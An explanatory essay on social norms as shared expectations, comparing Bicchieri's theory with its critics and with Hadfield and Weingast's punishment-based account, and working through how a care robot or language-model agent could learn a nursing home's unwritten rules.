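# Social norms as shared expectations, and how artificial agents learn and follow them

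## What an agent entering a community has to learn

A social norm, such as waiting one's turn in a queue, is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow because of what they expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes people's tendency, visible from an early age, to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their local community. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have mostly asked why people obey norms. Robots and software agents that work among people raise the further question of how a machine could learn and follow the norms of a particular group.

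*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test for software agents, gives the example of an employee on their first day at a care home. The employee has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. Nobody has written any of this down. A care robot there would have to learn the same things.

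Real newcomers report much the same thing. *'After mealtime is before mealtime'* (Stöhr, Mayer and Soom Ammann, 2022) draws on about 800 hours of fieldwork in two Viennese nursing homes. On her second day in one of them, Stöhr helped bring sixteen residents back from group therapy in the basement when only one of three lifts was working. One resident, Mrs Miran, reached her room after lunch had been served. A nursing assistant asked where she had been and told her that only leftovers remained, without giving either woman a chance to explain. Another resident, Mrs Schlink, left her walking frame behind, climbed the stairs and got to lunch on time, but the therapist was blamed for letting her walk. Stöhr, who calls herself a "rookie", learned that day that lateness for meals draws a reprimand, and that staff can be reprimanded as well as residents.

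### Habit, convention, norm, moral rule and law

Suppose the new employee notices five regularities in the first week: most residents doze after lunch, people with walking frames keep to the right in the corridor, nobody touches the remote control during one resident's quiz show, nobody hits a resident, and only nurses give injections. These look alike to someone watching, but differences would appear if some people stopped following them.

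The dozing is a shared habit, since each resident is tired and would sleep even if everyone else stayed awake. *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011, revised 2023) gives the example of morning tooth-brushing, which millions of people do, though none of them does it because of the others.

Keeping right is a convention, a regularity that each person wants to follow if others do, because it coordinates them. Keeping left would work just as well. But once people in the corridor have settled on the right, anyone who goes left runs into a walking frame, so people keep right mostly out of self-interest.

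The remote control, by contrast, is governed by a social norm. Some people in the room would rather watch something else, but they give that up and leave the remote alone. They do so because the others do, and because they believe the others think they should. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, locates norms in this tension between what a person would like to do and what suits the group, and lists the informal sanctions that back them: shaming, ridicule and ostracism for violations, and praise and status for compliance. People comply on the condition that others do, so "nobody else pays their dues" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's own.

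People hold to a moral rule whatever others do, or at least they do not accept other people's conduct as a justification for breaking it. For example, the fact that others hit residents does not excuse hitting one. A law is laid down explicitly by the state, in a text that gives the conditions, the people it binds and the penalty.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the list suggests. Bicchieri grants that it is debatable whether social and moral norms can be sharply separated, and points out that the same act can belong to different categories for different people. A devout man may wear a skullcap as part of a compact with God, and would wear it even alone on an island. Another man may wear one because the occasion has a dress code. A camera would record the same behavior in both cases, because the difference lies in each man's reasons.

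A robot has to treat these cases differently. If it copies the after-lunch lull and stops work for an hour, it is over-imitating, which means copying behaviour that neither the task nor any enforced rule requires. For the corridor, it only needs to copy others. For the remote control, it must also notice when the rule lapses, for example because the resident who watches the quiz show has moved out. It can look up the law. The moral rule is harder for any machine that learns by watching. If colleagues handle residents roughly, the robot must not conclude that rough handling is allowed, but it can't tell from watching alone when to stop learning from what it sees.

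### Why the building and the rulebook are not enough

Lunch in the Viennese homes comes in carts that timers keep locked until 11.30, so carers cannot serve it earlier. Staff also follow an implicit rule of clearing the food away about thirty minutes after serving it, but nothing physical stops them from leaving a plate for another ten minutes. One resident whom Stöhr and colleagues describe, Mrs Calek, eats slowly, will not admit that she needs longer, and stops when the dishes are taken away. A robot that mapped every door, drawer and timer in the building would learn about the locked carts but not about the thirty-minute rule. People can still physically do what a norm forbids. The remote control, for example, works for anyone who presses it, and the disapproval comes afterwards.

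A written list of rules would help a great deal, at least for a machine that can read. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of models that control a simulated household robot, took eleven episodes with stated house rules and reversed the relevant rules. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed ones. This suggests that strong models can act on an odd rule when someone states it, but it provides little evidence about weak models, because the check covers only cases where the model had already succeeded once.

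A community's norms are hard to list in full. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, describe normative environments as extremely dense, with almost every action classed as acceptable or not, and add that groups often articulate their norms incompletely. Many of the rules are also too local for an outsider to guess. In the homes that *Interventions maintaining eating Independence in nursing home residents* covers, staff watch friendships and tensions among the residents, decide together who sits at which table and in which seat, and then try not to change it, so an empty chair may well be someone's regular seat.

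Norms also change over time and differ between societies. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate they found 15 behaviours, such as singing, eating or arguing, in each of 10 situations, such as a bus, a library or a funeral. In the 26 societies where the researchers could compare the answers with a survey from twenty years earlier, norms had loosened overall but tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. The respondents were 27 years old on average and often students, so the data are a poor guide to the rules of a care home. The results are also averages over whole societies, so they would not show how two wards on the same street might differ.

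### What others do, what gets sanctioned, what people say

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell use *classification* to mean a group's shared sorting of actions into acceptable and punishable. In many groups the classification is entirely implicit. An outsider can then learn it by watching which actions people reliably choose without punishment and which they avoid or are punished for, and by asking members what is allowed.

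Conduct is the most plentiful of these and can be observed without troubling anyone, but it is ambiguous. *Activistic citizenship in nursing homes* (Sund, Hanisch and Fjetland, 2023) describes a Sunday morning in a Norwegian home where a resident called Monica sits in her regular recliner and adjusts the volume of the radio beside her. The other residents may accept that she controls the radio, or she may just sit nearest. To find out, an observer would need to see what happens when someone else reaches for it. To narrow down the explanations, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that artificial agents look for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. By this test, a norm is probably at work when residents sit through a quiz show they dislike, but isn't needed to explain their naps. Even so, some norms leave hardly any trace in conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy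 cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share. A visitor would have seen no sharing, even though a norm of sharing was the reason they hunted alone.

Sanctions are rarer and more informative. A sanction is any response that leaves whoever broke a norm worse off, from a frown to exclusion. It shows that somebody objects, but seldom what they object to. Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2023), in *Residents’ experiences of paternalism in nursing homes*, interviewed a resident who says good morning to everyone when she enters a room, gets no answer and wonders whether she said something wrong. According to Wynn and colleagues, people typically fall silent, keep away or withdraw their cooperation without naming the rule. The trouble over the lifts on Stöhr's second day was similarly hard to interpret.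 The therapist's reprimand concerned a resident who was on time but on foot, and Mrs Miran's concerned lateness, so a newcomer who heard only that the therapy group had caused trouble could have drawn several wrong lessons.

Asking is the quickest way to learn, when it works. Residents in one of the Viennese homes volunteered explanations of the ward's conventions to Stöhr. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) gave a humanoid robot called Pepper a simple ability to ask about norms. In each new place, Pepper asked its human partner three questions about whether it could perform particular actions, picked at random from a set of six. It built up a table of permissions for ten locations, but by chance never asked whether it could watch people in the library. The experimenter took the answers from earlier studies, whereas a robot in a care home would get them from people who forget rules they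 no longer notice or have reasons to keep quiet.

People may also disagree, because a care home holds more than one group. Stöhr and colleagues saw two residents swap meat for vegetables at lunch while the nurses were busy. The residents did this so that less food went back and nobody would question them about it, and they asked Stöhr not to tell the staff. A robot that learned from residents might classify the swap as acceptable, though one that learned from nurses probably would not. Someone has to decide whose classification the robot should learn, because more observation will not settle that.

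### How an artificial agent learns

In machine learning, an agent is anything that observes its situation, chooses among actions and is affected by the consequences. A reward is a number that scores those consequences. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and a training procedure adjusts it so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely in similar situations. Designers cannot foresee every case when they choose the reward. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares such a reward to an incomplete contract, the economist's term for an agreement that does not cover every situation.

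Sanctions can enter the reward as a penalty. Li and colleagues score each step as

reward = task reward − λ × ω

where ω is 1 if the agent draws a sanction at that step and 0 if it does not, and λ is a positive number that sets how much a sanction hurts. Some invented figures show the effect. Say that delivering a tray earns the care robot 10 points and every step costs 1. The direct route, in front of the television, takes 4 steps, and the way round takes 7. Without sanctions the direct route nets 6 and the detour 3, so the robot learns to block the screen. If residents always object and λ is 5, the direct route nets only 1 and the robot learns to go round. With λ at 2 the direct route still nets 4, and the robot carries on blocking the screen and collecting frowns. The same happens with λ at 5 if residents object only half the time, since the average penalty is then 2.5. An agent of this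 kind treats disapproval as a price, and theorists differ over whether paying or avoiding a price amounts to following a norm. There is also a prior problem: in a real common room nobody transmits ω, and an engineer would have to build the part that turns a sigh into a 1.

The robot then has to work out which of its actions caused the sigh. Finding which earlier action caused a later reward or loss is called credit assignment. Suppose the robot has just crossed in front of the television, beeped, set a tray down on the wrong side and taken an empty chair's place at the table, and a resident now turns away. If exactly one of these four acts is the cause, and the resident reacts the same way every time, the robot can identify it in two more visits. It repeats two of the acts on the first visit, which halves the candidates, and one of the remaining pair on the second. Real reactions are inconsistent,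 so it would need many more visits, and each experiment risks another offence. The robot can get the same kind of information without that risk by watching someone else be snubbed. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines *normative competence* as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust one's conduct.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. This makes learning harder, since the best action for one agent depends on what the others do, and their behaviour is changing too. The agents can also learn whether to sanction one another, which is why researchers use such systems to study how a norm becomes established in a group.

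Trial and error is slow. The reinforcement learners that Li and colleagues trained got a million steps of practice for each norm, while their other newcomers, which ran on language models, got 200. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To make the model an agent, a surrounding program gives it a written description of the situation and the goal, carries out the action the model writes down, and adds a description of the result to the text for the next turn. The weights don't change during this process, so the agent learns about a particular home only from the text it is given, and it loses what it learned if that text disappears. One of the agents that Wynn and colleagues tested, for example, kept a record of only its last ten encounters with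 a group. A care robot with that sort of memory could lose Monday's reprimand by Tuesday unless something had copied it into permanent notes.

Such an agent therefore knows about norms both from its weights, which store what people commonly write about care homes, queues and televisions, and from its current text, which records what has happened in this home. These two sources can conflict.

### What different studies can contribute

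In an experiment on the remote control rule, a researcher could tell some visitors that most others leave the remote alone, tell other visitors that the residents think one ought to leave it alone, and count how many in each group pick it up. Because only the belief varies, the experiment can show which expectation affects people's behavior, though a laboratory version would lack the residents and their long acquaintance with each other. A mathematical model or simulation can show whether a rule like this one would survive, or help other rules survive, under stated assumptions about who punishes whom. It cannot show whether any actual common room meets those assumptions.

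Tests of language models measure a particular system, and the results depend heavily on the rules the testers choose. *NormAct* (2026) uses familiar, unstated rules, such as waiting in a queue and keeping out of private rooms, and a model can pass by recalling what it read in training. Testers who want to see learning have to invent rules the model could not have met in training. They usually simplify the social life around the rules as well. In the test by Li and colleagues, for example, every sanction is public and immediate. Deployed systems meet people with real routines and irritations, and their record is the only evidence of how a community responds to a machine that gets its rules wrong. That record is also the hardest evidence to interpret, because a ward that takes in a robot usually changes in other ways during the same months.

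## The account of norms as shared expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri attributes the residents' restraint over the remote control to what each expects of the others. She defines social norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Philosophers and economists have since built on her definition and disputed it.

### The definition, clause by clause

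The definition concerns a rule, a type of situation and a population. The situation must be mixed-motive, meaning that people's interests conflict but they could all gain if everyone held back. For example, the rule might be to leave the remote control alone during somebody else's programme, and the population might be the ten residents who use the room. Each resident would like to control the television all day, but if everyone tried, nobody would see a programme through to the end.

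Bicchieri considers the rule a social norm among the residents if enough of them meet two conditions. The first, which she calls contingency, is that they know the rule exists and applies to this type of situation. A norm covers a family of situations and has exceptions that members understand. For example, people who feel bound to reciprocate gifts may not feel bound to reciprocate one that looks like a bribe.

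The other condition is a conditional preference. A resident prefers to follow the rule provided that she believes enough others follow it (her empirical expectation) and enough of them expect her to follow it (her normative expectation). These two beliefs are enough for some people, but others comply only if they also believe that those who expect them to comply would prefer that they do and may reward or punish them. Bicchieri therefore defines two versions of the normative expectation, one without sanctions and one with them.

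"Expect" is ambiguous here, because the others might only predict that a resident will leave the remote alone, as they predict that she will wear a coat in winter. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, remove the ambiguity by defining a normative expectation as a belief that enough others think one ought to conform. The "ought" has to express an obligation. People also think that a driver ought to keep right, but they often mean only that a driver who wants to stay alive had better do so.

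Whether a resident's preference is conditional depends on what she would do if her expectations changed. If she would leave the remote alone even in a room where everyone else grabbed it, she has a habit or a personal principle. The resident may never have thought about this. Bicchieri imagines a man who tells the truth almost automatically and doesn't realise, until somebody asks him, that he would lie if he were among liars. She accepts that people mostly follow norms without deliberating, and calls her definition a "rational reconstruction". It has to predict how behaviour changes with beliefs, but it need not describe anyone's conscious reasoning.

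Sanctions matter less in this definition than in some others. *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2017) defines norms as conventions backed by sanctions, whereas Bicchieri holds that a social norm may go unenforced. In her view, people comply out of fear, out of a wish to please, or because they accept others' expectations as legitimate, and only the last motive remains when nobody is watching. For example, a traveller may tip at a motorway diner despite probably never seeing the waiter again. She also argues that guilt cannot replace these expectations, because it depends on them. A man who has been lied to repeatedly, for instance, feels no guilt about lying back, even if somebody tells him that he is expected to be honest.

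The weak spot in Bicchieri's definition is the phrase "sufficiently large". She gives no number and allows each person a different threshold, so what matters is whether each person believes their own threshold has been reached. This is realistic, but the definition predicts little about a particular group until someone has measured the thresholds or changed people's expectations and observed the result.

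### Norms that nobody follows

Under Bicchieri's definition, a social norm exists if enough people would follow a rule given the right expectations, whether or not they currently have those expectations and follow it. Suppose seven of the ten residents would leave the remote alone if they expected at least five others to do the same, and seven such people are enough for a norm to exist. After a month of fighting over the television, each of the seven expects restraint from only two others, so all seven grab the remote. The norm still exists, even though a newcomer that week would see only grabbing, because the seven would follow the rule again if their expectations recovered.

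People can also avoid situations where a norm applies. In Bicchieri's retelling of Turnbull's account, the Ik not only hunted alone but also repaired leaking roofs at night. A neighbour who saw the work might have offered help, and the owner would then have owed a favour.

A convention, by contrast, exists only while people follow it. Once enough people in the corridor walk on the left, nobody has a reason to keep right. Following a norm means giving something up, so the reason for the norm can remain after people stop following it. When a machine that learns by watching sees people stop following a rule, it therefore has good evidence that the rule is gone if it was a convention, but weaker evidence if it was a norm.

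### Where the account comes from

Thomas Schelling, David Lewis and Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already used game theory to explain how people come to share rules. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which each person's action is a best reply to everyone else's. Schelling (1960) observed that when there are several equilibria, people can settle on one because it stands out. Lewis (1969) defined a convention as a regularity that almost everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. There must also be a different regularity that would have worked, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

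Ullmann-Margalit (1977) extended the approach to situations in which everyone ends up worse off when each person acts in their own interest, and argued that such situations generate the norms that solve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to explanations of this type, arguing that a norm's usefulness does not show why it arose and that many norms, such as those of racial segregation, are highly inefficient.

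Bicchieri keeps Lewis's conditional preference but drops the requirement that common knowledge sustain a convention. It is enough for each person to have an expectation about what the others will do. She also holds that a social norm, unlike a convention, is never an equilibrium of the situation people start in.

### How a norm changes the game

Two residents share a television, and each has a favourite programme. Each can cooperate, by leaving the remote alone during the other's programme, or defect, by changing the channel, and each decides without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a resident one more point whatever the other does, so two self-interested residents both defect and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection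 is its only Nash equilibrium.

Bicchieri proposes that a norm of cooperation changes what the residents prefer. A resident who follows the norm would most like both to cooperate, next both to defect, then to defect while the other cooperates, and last to cooperate while the other defects. When both residents have these preferences, they are playing a coordination game, in which each does best by doing what the other does.

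She puts this into a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome for a given person. In the notation of Bicchieri and Sontuoso, person i's utility from a combination of actions s is

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max over s₋ⱼ in L₋ⱼ · max over m ≠ j · {πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0}

Here πᵢ(s) is i's material payoff. Person j, who may be i or somebody else, breaks the norm, and s₋ⱼ is what everyone except j does. Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is the action that the norm prescribes to j in response, and L₋ⱼ contains the cases in which it prescribes one. The expression in braces is what another person m would have received if j had obeyed, minus what m actually receives, or zero if m did not lose by the breach. The two "max" operators pick out the largest such loss. The factor kᵢ, which is zero or more, measures how sensitive i is to the norm. With two people and one norm, the formula reduces to one's own payoff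 minus k times the loss that a breach causes its victim.

Suppose the norm is to answer cooperation with cooperation, and it prescribes nothing towards a defector. The victim of a breach then loses 2, getting 0 instead of the 2 that mutual cooperation would have brought.

| Self | Other | Material payoff to self | Utility to self with the norm | Utility if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
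| defects | cooperates | 3 | 3 − 2k | 1 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | −2k | −2 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is stable if 2 is more than 3 − 2k, which is to say if k exceeds one half for both residents. Below that level, defecting still pays whatever the other does. Mutual defection remains stable at every k, because someone who cooperates alone gets −2k, and that is always less than 1. So the norm makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, and which outcome the two reach depends on what they expect. (Bicchieri's full ranking, with mutual defection above defecting on a cooperator, needs k above 1.)

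If a resident thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p − 2k(1 − p) to her and defecting is worth (3 − 2k)p + (1 − p). Cooperating is better when p exceeds 1/2 + 1/(4k). This threshold is three quarters at k = 1 and five eighths at k = 2. It never falls to one half, however much she cares about the norm, because caring more also makes it worse to be the victim of a breach. In Bicchieri's own example, the lone defector gets 4 instead of 3, and Bicchieri concludes that a norm-follower will cooperate if she thinks the chance of meeting another norm-follower is above one half. But Bicchieri's utilities for k = 2 require a chance above five in seven, and the threshold only approaches one half as k becomes very large.

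The formula also distinguishes following a norm from being kind. For any value of k, defecting on a cooperator is worth 3 more than being defected on, so someone who fits the formula would prefer the first if those were the only options. Bicchieri suggests that a benevolent person would rather be defected on, provided the loss is not too large.

The formula has two gaps that would matter to anyone building it into a robot. First, it has no term for expectations about what one ought to do. Bicchieri offered it for cases in which the expectations are already in place, so an engineer who copied it would leave out the beliefs that define the account. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's 2015 version partly fixes this. It adds a switch that turns the norm term off unless a person believes that all the others will follow some rule, and it lets people be unsure which action the others consider appropriate.

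The other gap concerns silly rules, which bring no direct material benefit to anyone when followed. If custom requires shoes at lunch and a resident comes in slippers, nobody loses anything material, so k multiplies zero and the breach carries no penalty. Counting the other diners' annoyance as a loss would build the norm that needs explaining into the payoffs. The verbal definition has a similar problem, since it covers only situations in which people can gain from joint restraint, yet Bicchieri treats wearing a veil as a social norm.

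### What an agent would have to represent

An agent that followed norms in this sense would need to represent a reference group, predict what that group will do, and form a belief about what its members believe. The same conduct can mean different things in different groups. Bicchieri compares an office where people dress down on Fridays but nobody minds a colleague in a suit with a Los Angeles gang whose members punish anyone who departs from the dress code. In the Viennese home, the residents who swapped meat for vegetables without the nurses knowing were following one group's expectations and evading another's, so an agent that averaged the expectations of everyone in the building would misjudge both groups.

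An agent can use a group's past conduct to predict the next occasion only if it sorts occasions the way the group does. For example, residents who leave the remote alone during a quiz show may still pick it up during the advertisements. Bicchieri points out that people face the same problem. They can project a regularity onto a new case only if they judge it relevantly similar to the old ones, and they can coordinate only if they make the same judgments. Prohibitions are particularly hard to learn because the evidence for them is the absence of the forbidden act.

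The belief about other people's beliefs is the hardest to get, because nobody can observe those beliefs directly. It also has to be about the agent itself, since the definition concerns whether others expect *this* individual to conform. Residents who expect one another to leave the remote alone might well want a care robot to turn the volume down when they ask. Bicchieri allows for norms that one group imposes on another, in which case the empirical expectation concerns only members of the target group. If the residents had special rules for robots and theirs was the only robot in the home, it would have no other robots' conduct to forecast and would have to rely on what people think it ought to do.

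Li and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner with a penalty for each sanction. It represents none of these things, so on this account it could leave the remote alone for years without following a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for people, using the example of a ban on naked sunbathing at public beaches. Somebody who keeps clothes on only to avoid the penalty would do so whatever the other bathers did.

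This list rests on the idea, held by Bicchieri, that a norm can be reduced to the beliefs and desires of the people who take part in it. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, argues that theories which put individual attitudes first in this way are unsustainable. If so, the robot might know all the residents' attitudes and still not understand the norm, though it could predict a good deal of what the residents will do next.

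### When watching and asking both mislead

Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for when people privately reject a rule, wrongly believe that others accept it, and keep following it in public. Bicchieri's example is a community in which many women dislike wearing the veil, but each wears it because she believes enough people think she ought to. She sees all the other women wearing it and takes this as a sign of religious conviction, which strengthens her belief that they expect the same of her and may lead her to think she is the only one who objects.

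Suppose that eight of the ten residents are tired of the quiz show, but each thinks the other nine want it left on. A robot that watched the room would see everyone comply and infer strong support. A robot that asked each resident in private what she wants would learn that eight would like another channel, and it might infer that there is no norm. It would then fail to predict that all eight will leave the remote alone again tomorrow. To predict this, it would have to ask each resident what she thinks the *others* want. The answers would still help the robot predict what everyone will do, even though they would be wrong about what the others want.

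People's predictions of how others will behave can be wrong in the same way. Bicchieri cites a survey in Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A system that learned from landlords' descriptions of each other would have greatly underestimated how many were willing to rent to unmarried couples.

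The rule about the quiz show would not count as a norm on every definition. Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, require that a significant proportion of the group hold the relevant attitude and that a significant proportion know this. Two residents out of ten would hardly count as a significant proportion. On Bicchieri's definition, the residents' mistaken beliefs are enough to make the rule a norm. Her definition seems more useful for predicting conduct, while Brennan's is closer to what the residents would endorse if they talked to each other.

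A robot that knew the results of both surveys could also end the norm by reading them out. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private behaviour can decay very quickly once people learn how many others break them. Her theory does not cover whether a machine should correct people's mistaken beliefs about how many others break a norm.

### The critics and the reply

In 2010 the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* published three comments on Bicchieri's book, together with her response.

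In *Social norms as choreography*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2010) argues that explaining norms takes a different concept from game theory, because a norm usually does more than pick one equilibrium out of several. It gives each person a cue about what to do, as a choreographer does. His main example is traffic lights. Nothing in the original game between two cars at a crossing corresponds to "go on green", so the rule is an equilibrium only of a larger game that includes the lights. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

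His argument about property also applies to an armchair that two residents want. Suppose getting the chair is worth 4 and losing a quarrel over it is worth −8. If both insist, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets −2 on average. If only one insists, that one gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If neither insists, they share the chair and get 2 each. When nothing distinguishes the residents, the equilibrium is for each to insist half the time, which gives each an average of 1. If they instead follow the rule that whoever sat down first keeps the chair, they don't quarrel, and each gets 2 on average if both are equally likely to get there first. To follow that rule, a newcomer has to notice who sat down first, even though this doesn't affect how comfortable the chair is.

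So far, this objection amends Bicchieri's account more than it refutes it. Once traffic lights are working, obeying them is in nearly every driver's interest, so the rule is a convention on Bicchieri's classification. It becomes a social norm when people start to blame reckless drivers for endangering others. Gintis himself calls her claim that norms transform mixed-motive games "generally on the mark", with exceptions.

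Gintis also accepts that cues are not always enough. In his example, police officers incur a personal cost for reporting a crime, perhaps because the offender belongs to their ethnic group or has offered a bribe, and the town cannot observe that cost. If the reward for an accurate report is w, a purely self-interested officer reports only when the cost is no higher than w. Officers who have absorbed a culture of honesty will bear a cost of up to w + α, where α is the strength of that culture. Gintis's α and Bicchieri's k play much the same role, and neither theory derives its parameter from anything more basic. This supports the conclusion of *Norms as Equilibria* (Lahno, 2016), which compares the two theories and argues that a pure theory of rational choice cannot fully explain why norms motivate people.

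The philosopher Shaun Nichols questioned whether the preference to follow a norm is conditional at all. His evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. In *Emotions, norms, and the genealogy of fairness* (2010), he agrees with Bicchieri that a norm of equal division helps to explain what players do, but holds that at least some people want to follow it even when they do not expect others to. He suggests that natural envy may be part of the reason such norms last so well. Daniel Hausman had made a related objection in *Fairness and Social Norms*, first published in 2008. He praised the theory of norms but argued that it cannot explain the ultimatum results without a theory of fairness, and he criticised the way Bicchieri builds norms into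 preferences.

Bicchieri's definition allows for some people who follow a norm unconditionally. It requires only that enough people have conditional preferences, and she grants in her book that some hold to reciprocity for deep moral reasons even when others betray them. The number of such people affects whether the rule survives visible breaches. If most of a group has conditional preferences, a run of breaches can bring the rule down, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's story of an honest community that turns dishonest after a large band of thieves moves in. If a third of the group would follow the rule regardless, their compliance keeps everyone else's empirical expectations from collapsing. An observer who sees only compliance can't tell these two kinds of group apart, but experimenters can by changing what people expect.

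Brian Skyrms and Kevin Zollman studied norms through evolutionary models, in which successful behaviour spreads through a population. Their *Evolutionary considerations in the framing of social norms* shows how one norm could come to govern several different games, so that people behave in a way that looks irrational when any one game is considered alone, as when a responder turns down a low offer in the ultimatum game. They also show how arbitrary tags or signals could lead to radically different play in strategically identical situations. This makes the contingency clause more important, because an agent that worked out everybody's payoffs perfectly could still apply the wrong norm if the group sorts situations by labels unrelated to payoffs.

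In *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior*, Bicchieri (2010) responds on three issues, which correspond roughly to the three comments: how social norms relate to personal ones, how game theory can adequately represent norms, and what models of how norms emerge should explain about normative expectations. The third issue gives her the strongest argument against the evolutionary approach, because a simulated population can settle into equal sharing without any member believing that anybody ought to share. *Taught rules*, a later paper on instruction and the evolution of norms, suggests how such beliefs could enter the process. Members of a group monitor newcomers and correct them, and correcting someone involves the attitudes that make a regularity into a norm. Bicchieri's own account is also incomplete here, because it describes expectations that support one another without explaining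 how people first come to hold them.

Philosophers who start from human psychology and its evolution raise the broadest objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a human tendency to adopt and enforce norms, and some of these philosophers think people also come to follow norms for their own sake. They accept Bicchieri's account of the cases it covers but find it too narrow for a complete theory. She can classify such motives as moral or personal norms, but that does not help a robot that has to predict what people will do. Suppose a resident has left the remote alone for so many years that doing so has become a matter of principle. A robot that tracked only expectations would predict that she will start changing channels once the others do, and it might act on that prediction by changing channels itself. She would still leave the remote alone, and would probably object to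 the robot touching it.

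## Other accounts of what keeps a norm in place

On Bicchieri's account, a resident may leave the remote control alone even if nobody would do anything about her picking it up. The law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast build their theory around how other people would respond to a violation.

### Norms as the result of coordinated punishment

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) try to explain how a group can keep order without police or courts that force people to obey. They start from punishment because compliance is easier to explain. If people expect others to punish an act, and the punishment would outweigh what they gain from the act, self-interest is enough to make them avoid it. It is harder to explain why ordinary people would take the trouble to punish, especially on someone else's behalf, and how they would all come to punish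 the same acts.

Their model has one seller and two buyers who deal with each other repeatedly. In a care home, the seller could be a hairdresser who visits every week, and the buyers two residents who pay in advance. Suppose a resident pays 6 for a haircut that is worth 10 to her and costs the hairdresser 3 to do properly. Now and then the hairdresser gets a chance to save the 3 by doing a careless job, which makes the haircut worthless to the resident. Her only way to punish this is to skip next week's appointment. If everyone values next week's payoffs at 0.9 of this week's, losing one customer for a week costs the hairdresser 2.7, which is less than the 3 saved, so careless work is deterred only if both residents stay away, which raises the loss to 5.4.

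The residents also disagree about what counts as cutting corners. One objects to cold water and the other to haste, and neither can predict the other's objections. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that announces which acts are wrongful but cannot enforce anything. When the hairdresser commits one of these acts, both residents boycott him, regardless of which one suffered.

A resident who boycotts the hairdresser goes without a haircut, even though the damage is already done. In the model, she has no sympathy for the other resident and no desire for revenge. She boycotts because the others would otherwise infer that the announced classification no longer suits her and that she will not join future boycotts. From then on, the hairdresser could cut corners freely.

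Boycotting is worthwhile for her only if the classification covers enough of the acts she objects to. Suppose an undeterred hairdresser would wrong her one week in five. By boycotting, she gives up an appointment worth 2 to her on average. If the classification covers a share r of the acts she objects to, deterrence saves her 2r a week from next week on, and those savings are worth 18r to her today. She boycotts only if 18r is more than 2, so the classification must cover more than one in nine of those acts. If she valued next week's payoffs at 0.6 of this week's, the savings would be worth only 3r, and the classification would have to cover more than two in three. She must also think the other resident is likely enough to join in.

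This is why the classification has to be common to the group. A resident who boycotts alone gives up her appointment and deters nobody, so she has to predict how the other resident and the hairdresser will classify the act. They in turn have to predict that she will make the same prediction, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, conclude that such a system can tolerate much less ambiguity than any single member could. Ambiguity also makes boycotts unreliable as signals. If a resident keeps her appointment after a borderline act, the others can't tell whether she has given up on the system or classified the act differently.

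The 2014 article describes social norms as evaluations of behaviour that people expect any representative member of their community to share. The model relies on an institution that announces which acts are wrongful. The common room has no such institution, so the model applies there only by extension. Hadfield and Weingast think that norms can arise without one when everyone judges alike, but that people need one when their judgements differ. Ten residents with different habits probably fall between these cases. The model also shows only that an orderly outcome can hold once a group has reached it, not how the group gets there.

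This account makes the learning task fairly concrete for an artificial agent. The agent has to learn how the group sorts acts into punishable and acceptable ones, well enough to predict how members would sort an act that nobody has tried yet. It need not care about the rule. The reinforcement learner that Li and colleagues trained would comply as a normal member does, but it never sanctions anyone, which is half of a member's role in this account. If a robot kept bringing tea to a resident whom everyone else was shunning for grabbing the remote, it might weaken the deterrent. Hadfield has since based an engineering agenda for AI agents on this model.

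An uncomfortable implication of the model is that the classification has to serve only the people whose help is needed to punish violations. Hadfield and Weingast grant that if two members of an elite could deter the seller by themselves, their result would not require the rules to protect a peasant. A resident with advanced dementia, whose disapproval has no consequences for anyone, could be in the peasant's position. A robot that learned the rules from sanctions alone might then learn that wrongs against her do not count.

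### Norms as shared attitudes

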